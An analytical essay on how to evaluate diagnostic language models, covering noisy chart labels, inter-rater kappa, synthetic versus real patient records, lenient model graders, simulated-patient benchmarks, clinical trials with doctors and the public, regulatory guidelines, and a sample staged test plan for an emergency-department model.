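Errors in patients' charts limit the F1 score that an accurate model can reach. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure. The chart records it for 90 of them and also, wrongly, for 18 of the other 900. Scored against the chart, a model that identifies exactly the 100 who have it gets 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 18 false negatives, so its F1 score is 180/208, or 0.87. Another model could score higher only by repeating some of the chart's mistakes.

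For many diagnoses, nobody knows how many errors the charts contain, but researchers can measure how often doctors agree. The usual statistic is kappa, which is 0 when two doctors agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. Kappa was 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

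Kappa converts easily into an F1 score. If both doctors diagnose a disorder in the same share p of patients, and one doctor's diagnoses serve as the reference for the other's, then

F1 = p + κ × (1 − p)

If two doctors each diagnose depression in 30% of patients and their agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.28, the second doctor's F1 score against the first doctor's diagnoses is 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about 0.50. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same frequency, the score is 0.77.

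A model that scores 0.95 for depression on real records would therefore agree with the reference far better than a second psychiatrist does, and researchers should find out why. The record may reveal the diagnosis, for instance by listing an antidepressant prescription. The researchers may have selected only clear cases, or the model may have learned the habits of the doctors who wrote the charts. The high score may also have legitimate causes. Patients in the field trials could describe their symptoms differently to each clinician, whereas a model reads the same text the reference diagnosis came from. And a model may agree with a panel's majority view more often than any one member does.

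The reference answers can also favour one model over another. One study in the Alzheimer's review compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on extracting cognitive test scores from clinical notes. People had corrected GPT-4's own output to produce the reference answers, so any GPT-4 error they missed counted as correct, a bias the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4 was marked correct 83–90% of the time and Llama 2 68–75%.

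A model may agree closely with doctors and still do poorly against carefully adjudicated answers, or the reverse. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* tested commercial language models on 288 emergency visits, asking them to identify those where staff had missed a chance to diagnose. The models were about equally good at separating visits with a missed chance from those without, but they used different thresholds for flagging a visit, so they agreed with physicians to different degrees.

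Defenders of synthetic tests can fairly reply that only a synthetic record comes with an answer anyone can verify. The DDXPlus generator gave the 79-year-old woman a collapsed lung, so that is her diagnosis whatever a doctor thinks. This advantage is decisive for some purposes. If a generated letter states a tumour's size, a model that extracts a different size is wrong.

In a synthetic diagnostic record, the only certain fact is which disease the generator started from. A competent doctor might not be able to infer that disease from the record, and the diagnostic program behind DDXPlus often ranked another disease first. Real depression has no such certain label, because no laboratory test exists for it and careful clinical judgement is the only standard.

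Some real diagnoses are almost as certain as simulated ones, because a pathologist can examine a removed appendix, a laboratory can grow the bacterium, or a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. But these patients are unrepresentative, since doctors operate on and biopsy people whose illness already looks serious. For other patients, researchers can use later follow-up or ask several doctors to review each case independently.

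### A hit rate of 97.4%

The scoring method can produce a very high figure even on real records. Sarvari and Al-fagih tested about twenty language models on 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a set of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The reference diagnoses were the patients' billing codes, an average of 14.4 each. A second language model judged whether each answer covered each code. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, 97.4%.

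The hit rate of 97.4% means that Gemini found 5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses. The admissions had about 14,400 codes in all, but the judge excluded 8,482 of them. Many of these exclusions are fair, because some codes, such as homelessness, are not diagnoses, and others depend on information that the records lacked, such as an electrocardiogram for an irregular heartbeat. But Gemini matched only 40% of all the codes, and the 97.4% figure depends on whether the judge excluded the right ones.

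The procedure also seems to favour the models. In the paper's examples, the judge first decides whether the model's answer already covers a code and, if it does not, whether anyone could have inferred the diagnosis from the record. A difficult diagnosis therefore counts if the model finds it but may be excluded if the model misses it. The totals fit this reading. With the same patients and the same judge, 5,921 diagnoses counted for Gemini 2.5 and only 5,045 for OpenAI's o4-mini. O4-mini found 20% fewer diagnoses than Gemini, yet its hit rate was less than 6 points lower, at 91.8%.

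The hit rate also depended on which model judged the diagnoses. GPT-4.1's diagnoses had a hit rate of 99.8% when the older GPT-4 Turbo judged them and 96.8% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4 Turbo counted ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, as correctly diagnosed because the answer mentioned mild heart failure, which can cause it. Sarvari and Al-fagih conclude that such leniency probably inflated the scores and recommend that human experts check the grading.

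A hit rate is recall, so wrong suggestions don't lower it. The prompt in these experiments asked for main diagnoses and up to three alternatives to each, and some of the hits were alternatives. Sarvari and Al-fagih reasonably did not report precision, because a sound diagnosis may be missing from the billing codes. Without precision, the 97.4% hit rate can't be compared with an F1 score of 97.4%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls for researchers to report the judge model, its prompt, the data used to validate it and its common errors, all of which readers would need to interpret such a figure.

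### The abdominal pain cases, 2024 to 2026

MIMIC-CDM, another test drawn from MIMIC-IV, shows how quickly models have improved on real records. It covers 2,400 patients who came to the Boston hospital's emergency department with acute abdominal pain. According to *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis, 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The records named the main diagnosis so often that the dataset's makers had to replace it with underscores.

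In 2024, researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 and several models derived from it with four hospital doctors. On 80 patients with complete records, the doctors' diagnoses were correct 88.8% of the time on average, and every model did significantly worse. Over the whole dataset, three of the models named the correct disease for 58.8% to 67.8% of patients. When these models had to request each examination themselves, their accuracy fell to between 45.5% and 54.9%. They often skipped tests that guidelines require, and they misread laboratory values even with the normal range printed beside them. The results support the researchers' conclusion that the models they tested were not ready for clinical use.

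Models have since passed the level the makers described. In *MedGuideX* (2026), Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models of 2024, diagnoses 80.4% of the complete records correctly, and DeepSeek-V4 reaches 90.1%. The best version of Ren and colleagues' agent was right for 90.4% of the 80 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed, compared with 88.8% for the doctors. The agent had to request its own tests, while the doctors had all the results from the start. The difference in accuracy is about one patient in 80, so the agent matched the doctors, but it is unclear whether it is better. It had also learned from its notes on other patients at the same hospital.

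MIMIC-CDM is a narrow test, however. Every patient has one of four diseases, whereas a doctor in an emergency department doesn't know that the cause is one of four. For 82.7% of the patients with appendicitis, a radiologist's report describes the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. *MedGuideX* also reports results on ER-Reason, another test of diagnosis in emergency departments.

| Model | MIMIC-CDM, complete records | ER-Reason |
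|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.0 | 85.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.6% | 34.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.6% | 34.4% |

The four models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, though three of the scores on ER-Reason are nearly equal. A developer who validated DeepSeek-V4 only on the Boston cases would have had no warning of the 24.0% result.

The same work also includes evidence in favour of synthetic training. The researchers turned clinical guidelines into short programs, used the programs to generate questions with known answers, and trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on those questions. Accuracy rose modestly on two tests that did not come from these programs, from 81.6% to 85.2% on the Boston records and from 25.7% to 28.7% on ER-Reason.

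### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Three recent guidelines cover studies of this kind. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for medical research with language models that emphasises transparency, human oversight and task-specific performance. Of its 19 main items and 50 sub-items, 14 main items and 32 sub-items apply to every study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum reporting criteria for tests of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes an item on the tool's intended use and its place in the clinical workflow, which most papers on synthetic records leave vague.

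PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* adds that the questions include whether the participants are representative, whether the inputs would be available at the time of use, and whether data leaked. A held-out test on DDXPlus could satisfy the question about leakage but would fail the one about representative participants.

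Researchers follow these guidelines unevenly. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM. Many left out details of the data or the prompts, and few considered fairness or how a hospital would use the model. A paper on a weak model could still meet every item, because the guidelines cover reporting and set no minimum performance.

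In the European Union, software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is a medical device, normally in a class that requires clinical evidence and a certificate from an independent body. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including the use of test data that adequately represent the people on whom doctors will use the system. Held-out synthetic records can meet the Act's definition of an independent evaluation much more easily than its requirement for representative data. In the United States, software that diagnoses patients is also generally a medical device, but the law exempts some tools that advise health professionals if those professionals can independently review the basis for the advice. Tools that give diagnoses directly to patients do not qualify for this exemption.

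American rules can apply before a company sells anything. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board reviewing a silent test must determine whether the software is a medical device under FDA rules, which can bring further oversight. The board must also require checks for bias across patient groups.

Regulatory approval does not establish that a model helps doctors diagnose better. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which Prof. Valmed, an EU-certified language model, shortened the time per case but did not improve diagnostic accuracy.

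## Tests with clinicians and patients

Few evaluations have doctors use the diagnostic model, as the trial of Prof. Valmed did. More often, clinicians judge whether synthetic records look real, check the model's answers without knowing their source, or diagnose the same cases so that developers can compare their scores with the model's. The title of *Synthetic Hospital* describes the benchmark as "physician-validated". That term could refer to any of these tasks, each of which supports a different conclusion.

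| What clinicians do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether synthetic records look real | Whether single records are plausible | Whether the whole collection has the right diseases, combinations of findings and hard cases |
| Check the model's answers blind | How often the answers are right, and how much harm the wrong ones could do | Whether anyone would act on the answers |
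| Diagnose the same cases | How hard the cases are, and how the model compares with those doctors under those conditions | Whether doctors do better with the model than without it |
| Use the model at work | Whether diagnoses, working time or patients' health change | Whether the same would happen in another clinic |

### Records that look real

*Synthetic Hospital* contains 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits between them. It groups practice questions for American medical exams that could plausibly concern the same person, then uses the language model Kimi 2.5 to turn each group into a continuous record. Ten licensed physicians reviewed five of these patients and five real ones from MIMIC-IV, and judged whether each was real. They got 53 of 100 judgments right (95% interval 43% to 63%), where guessing would give about 50. They did not agree on which records were fake, and seven of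 the ten mistook one of the synthetic patients for a real one.

The team first made the real records comparable to the synthetic ones. A program sorted them into the same 18 sections, spelled out abbreviated laboratory results, cut X-ray reports down to their conclusions, and dropped the sections that only one kind of record could have, including the real doctors' assessments and plans. The remaining sentences stayed as the doctors had written them. This step was sensible, because the physicians could otherwise have spotted the real records by their layout. But the 53% applies to real records without much of their usual untidiness, which a model in a hospital would have to handle.

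*MENTALBENCH* (2026) is a test of psychiatric diagnosis. Its developers worked with two experts to encode the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders in a graph, and three language models used the graph to write 24,750 cases. Two experts then rated 220 of them from 1 to 5 for natural language, clinical realism and diagnostic validity. Both experts' averages were above 4.3 on every measure. Cases that deliberately leave two diagnoses open received the lowest ratings, which on one measure were 4.20 from one expert and 4.02 from the other. The experts rated only synthetic cases, so it is unclear how real notes would have scored.

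A doctor who reads records one at a time can miss errors that appear only across the whole set. GPT-4o gave a penicillin allergy to too many of Poulett and colleagues' patients, but each note would have looked normal on its own because many real patients have this allergy.

The same is true of the links between diseases and findings. A doctor who reads one influenza record with a sudden high fever can't tell whether 90% of such patients have the fever, as in the earlier example's generator, or 60%, as in its clinic. Five influenza records that all include the fever would be a clue, since the generator would produce such a run 59% of the time and the clinic only 8% of the time. But a reviewer who gets five records about five different diseases sees no such run. Reviewers also can't notice patients the generator never produces, such as the unclear cases that DDXPlus discarded.

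*Synthetic Hospital* states that its study tests single records and not the population, that its mix of cases comes from teaching material by design, and that rare or atypical illness may be under-represented. The benchmark also does not deliberately simulate gaps, contradictions or documentation errors.

Synthetic records can also be useful without looking real. Gan and colleagues' seizure letters, for example, were useful although they didn't look real. It is still worth having a doctor spend a few hours checking whether records are realistic, because this quickly catches gross errors.

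### Synthetic tests that models fail

Like CLIMB, both benchmarks are hard. The best of 22 models on *MENTALBENCH*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 62.69% of the cases exactly right. Accuracy varied widely across four kinds of case.

| Model | Complete clinical summary | Patient's own fragmentary account | Two diagnoses fit | One fits, and a similar one doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
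| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.3% | 84.2% | 54.2% | 28.6% |

A developer who had tested only complete summaries would have seen a score of 94% and stopped testing. In the last two columns, the models could choose one or more of four options, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually chose one diagnosis even when two fit the evidence. Qwen3 more often named both, including when the text ruled one out. All the models did well on cases with one right answer when the prompt told them to pick only one. They evidently knew the disorders but could not tell how many fit the evidence, and a doctor would not know that number in advance to put it in the prompt. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

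The main task in *Synthetic Hospital* is to read a patient's whole chart and list the diagnoses, scored with an F1 that gives severe conditions more weight. Kimi 2.5 scored highest of the ten models at 0.73, ahead of GPT-5.3 at 0.70. Kimi 2.5 had also written the records and extracted the candidate diagnoses from the exam questions, so it may have had a small advantage. Seven physicians who did the task for 13 of the patients averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.89.

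Having physicians take the test also revealed a problem with one of its measures. On chart summaries, models scored between 0.39 and 0.55, while the physicians scored 0.05, even though doctors can summarise charts. The measure counts how many of a long list of key findings (20 in the developers' example) appear in the summary, and the physicians probably wrote a few lines about what mattered most. Without their scores, a reader might have assumed the measure was sound and taken 0.55 for a mediocre result.

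The difficulty also depends on how a model gets the record. When models searched the chart themselves through a simulated hospital system, GPT-5.3's score rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on 100 patients. Llama 4 Scout had been one of the weakest models, and its score rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The patients were the same, so difficult illnesses alone can't explain the lower scores.

### A written case and a patient who has to be questioned

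A complete written case is easier to diagnose than a patient, even if its wording is perfectly realistic, because it already includes the answers to questions a doctor would have to ask. The DDXPlus record of the 79-year-old woman includes a family history of collapsed lungs, which a doctor starting from "chest pain at rest" would have had to think to ask about.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 general models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, one step at a time. (This is a different Rao from the lead researcher on the review of 59 synthetic-data studies.) The models had to pick out the possible diagnoses (differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic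 uncertainty* reports a failure rate above 80% for every model on differential diagnosis. The failure rate was lowest for the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information.

The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of seven options correctly 80% of the time would still fail 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). In the researchers' regression, which evidently gives credit for partly correct lists, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential than for final diagnosis. The researchers left optional reasoning modes switched off. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have failed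 by the same rule. The 21-point gap is still large, and it appears at the stage where a doctor would most want a second opinion.

Even this test gave the model the findings at each stage. In *AgentClinic*, the model has to get them by questioning a patient played by GPT-4, with a limit of 20 exchanges. Among 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, getting 62.1% of diagnoses right, and GPT-4 got 51.6%. Three physicians under the same rules averaged 54%, but with a spread of 28.5 points, so their average is nearly useless for comparison.

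A simulated patient also affects a model's questioning. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, analysed conversations between seven models and a simulator about 957 published cases. They point out that the simulator's replies and the limit on exchanges, as well as the model's own judgement, affect when it stops asking questions. For example, if the simulator replies that no further test results are available, the model may abandon a line of inquiry. This would not happen in a real hospital, where any test a doctor orders will produce a result.

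### Doctors and models on the same cases

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations of step-by-step diagnosis. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what each question or test would show. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to anything the published case didn't cover. The team found that participants could infer from this which tests were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the gatekeeper now invents results that fit the case.

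Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others for consistency. *Science* published the study of MAI-DxO on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

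The system's apparent lead over doctors depends on the conditions the doctors work under. The 2025 version of the study reported that the system was four times as accurate as generalist physicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) gives the 2026 headline result as "more than twice as accurate", which matches scores of 83% for the system and 36% for the doctors. On the emergency cases, the system was 1.7 times as accurate. The doctors worked alone, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams, although patients with illnesses this unusual would normally see specialists. The doctors' seniority can matter as much. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a prenatal diagnosis exam in which language models matched or beat a mid-career physician overall, but on questions built around a patient's case,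 even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

The gatekeeper is another reason for caution. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and decided that none gave the diagnosis away. The true leak rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would allow a leak in up to 11% of cases with 20 requests each. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a missing test result, so its results fit the case, whereas some real tests come back falsely positive or falsely negative. And since all 304 journal cases involve a disease worth publishing, they can't be used to estimate how often the system would suggest a rare disease in a patient who has a cold.

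Unlike a complete written case, the simulation measures the cost of getting the information. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy on its own but ordered tests costing $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. One version of MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 at $2,397 per case.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center made a similar comparison with real patients, also published in *Science*, in April 2026. They graded diagnoses at three points, from triage in the emergency department to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, and M3 Global Research reports that the study included 76 emergency patients. In the early stage, the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of cases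 and physicians did so in roughly 50% to 55%, according to a *Science* news report that Human Progress reposted. The model's lead is about nine to thirteen patients, and with 76 patients the margin of error on 67% is almost 11 percentage points either way.

This is better evidence than any simulated case because the charts came from real emergency department patients. But it doesn't test questioning, since the model read what nurses and doctors had already asked and written down. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently. It has not given a start date. As described, the study would be the first to test the model's questioning outside a simulation, but it would still compare the system with doctors rather than test doctors who use it.

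### Who marks the answers

When doctors and models write diagnoses in their own words, a grader has to decide whether "bacterial endocarditis" matches "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". In Microsoft's test, o3 grades each diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the treatment would stay largely the same. To check o3's grading, physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from doctors. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict. This is much better than GPT-4 Turbo's grading, which Sarvari and Al-fagih found to be lenient.

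Clinicians who mark answers can also find problems that automatic matching misses, such as a reference diagnosis that is itself wrong, or a wrong answer that would send a patient home with a blood clot. They need to be blind to the source of each answer, because knowing that it came from a machine may make them mark it more harshly or more leniently. A long, fluent paragraph reveals that a model wrote it, so answers from doctors and models must be in the same format. Each answer also needs a second reviewer. In the study by Rao, Esmail and colleagues, one medical student marked each response, which is acceptable with a key that lists the right options but would not be enough for judging harm.

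Reviewers who mark a model's answers judge only the text, however well they do it. They can't tell whether a doctor on a night shift would read an approved answer, believe it and change the treatment.

### The model in use

Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 70 of 100 patients, and a model is right about 80. The model is right about 20 of the 30 patients the doctor gets wrong, and wrong about 10 of the 70 the doctor gets right. A doctor who always knew when to follow the model would be right about 90 patients, and one who followed it only when it was wrong would be right about 60. A doctor who switched to the model's answer for half of the patients in each group would be right about 75, fewer than the model alone. We can't predict which of these will happen from separate scores for the doctor and the model.

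Like the Prof. Valmed trial, an earlier one found no clear gain in accuracy. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work on up to six written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of its advantage.

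The loss was much larger when the users were members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some did not take up a correct suggestion from the model.

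The Oxford team also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulated users were articulate and did not leave out their symptoms, and synthetic records are easier than real ones for much the same reasons. A developer who had tested a chatbot only on simulated users would have overestimated how well it worked with real people.

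The most favourable evidence comes from ordinary clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that read their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible errors. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients of clinicians with and without the tool did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

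The Nairobi study is stronger evidence than a vignette study because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their usual work. However, OpenAI took part in it, and the reviewers judged errors from written notes, which the tool could improve without changing the care itself. The tool's design may explain part of its success. The doctors in Goh's study had to decide to consult GPT-4 and think of what to ask it, whereas the clinicians in Nairobi got alerts automatically. The tool used a general model with no fine-tuning on simulated patients, so the result doesn't establish the reliability of models like those trained on DDXPlus. It does show that the sixth premise, that people do better with the model than without it, can hold.

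### A test plan for one imagined model

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on simulated patients, and it scores an F1 of 0.98 on simulated patients held out from training. The model reads the first notes on adults who come to an emergency department short of breath and lists up to five possible diagnoses. Doctors would see the list before ordering tests. The worst mistake would be to leave out one of four conditions that can kill within hours: a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung or a severe allergic reaction. Assume one patient in ten has one of these.

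The limits in the following plan are illustrative. A real team would agree them with doctors before seeing any results.

| Step | Who does the work | Cases | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the synthetic records again | Two emergency doctors who can't see the labels | 200 synthetic records | Nothing, but too few matches mean a new test set |
| Test on real records | Five pairs of doctors, and a senior doctor for disagreements | 2,000 consecutive patients | The model lists 170 or fewer of about 200 dangerous conditions, or lists one for more than half of the other patients |
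| Compare with doctors, blind | Three reviewers who treated none of the patients | 300 patients, two lists each | The model's list is dangerous for at least 15 more patients than the doctors' |
| Run silently on live patients | The hospital's software staff and one doctor | Eight weeks of arrivals | The model fails the limits from the test on real records, and the cause can't be fixed |
| Trial in use | 40 emergency doctors and an independent safety committee | About 2,200 patients | Doctors drop correct diagnoses because of the model more often than they correct wrong ones |

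In the first step of the plan, doctors read each synthetic record and write down up to five diagnoses. If their lists omit the disease the generator assigned for more than 40 of the 200 patients, the F1 score of 0.98 largely measures how well the model has learned patterns specific to the generator. The company would then replace the test set and continue with the plan, because the fault would be in the test and the model might still be good.

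The real records should come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. The model gets only the first notes. Two doctors read each complete chart, including test results and anything that happened in the next 30 days, and each writes down a diagnosis without seeing the model's list or the other's answer. At ten minutes a chart, each of the ten doctors would spend about 67 hours reading. Where the two doctors differ, the senior doctor reads the chart without knowing who wrote which answer. If that doctor agrees with neither, the three meet. If they still can't agree, they mark the case as uncertain, and the team calculates the results twice, once with all uncertain cases counted in the model's favour and once with all of them counted against it.

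A model that lists 170 of 200 dangerous conditions has a sensitivity of 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%, so it almost certainly falls short of a 90% target. If the model lists 180 or more, the team goes on to the blind comparison. If it lists 171 to 179, the team adds another 2,000 patients before deciding. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a model that can list five conditions per patient could name all four dangerous ones every time and never miss one.

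The team also reports how well the paired doctors agreed before anyone resolved their disagreements. If their kappa for dangerous conditions is 0.7, one doctor's F1 score against the other's answers would be about 0.73. It would be fairer to compare the model's F1 on real patients with that score than with the 0.98.

For the blind comparison, other emergency doctors read the same first notes as the model and list up to five diagnoses. Half of the 300 patients should have one of the dangerous conditions, because a random sample would contain only about 30. Three reviewers see both lists in the same format and in random order, together with the settled diagnosis. A list counts as dangerous if at least two of them judge that following it would delay urgent treatment. The model and the doctors work separately first, and the doctors use the model afterwards. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language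 Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used the same order, with four models and a group of physicians working on the same 40 cases.

In the trial, every doctor writes down a diagnosis for each patient, and a computer then randomly decides whether to show the model's list. The doctor can revise the diagnosis before ordering tests. This takes a little time, but it shows which diagnoses the model changed and in which direction. If doctors diagnose 75% of patients correctly without the model, the team needs about 1,090 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. It would need more if some doctors are much better than others. Pairs of doctors determine the true diagnoses as before, without knowing which patients' doctors saw the list.

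The safety committee reviews every dangerous condition that doctors found late, and can end the trial early if such delays are more common in the group with the model. If patients were going to type in their own symptoms, the company would have to run the trial with patients using the model themselves, because the Oxford results show that a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well patients do with it.

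If a trial found no harm and no gain in accuracy, the company's product would be like Prof. Valmed. The company could fairly advertise any time that doctors saved, but not better diagnoses.
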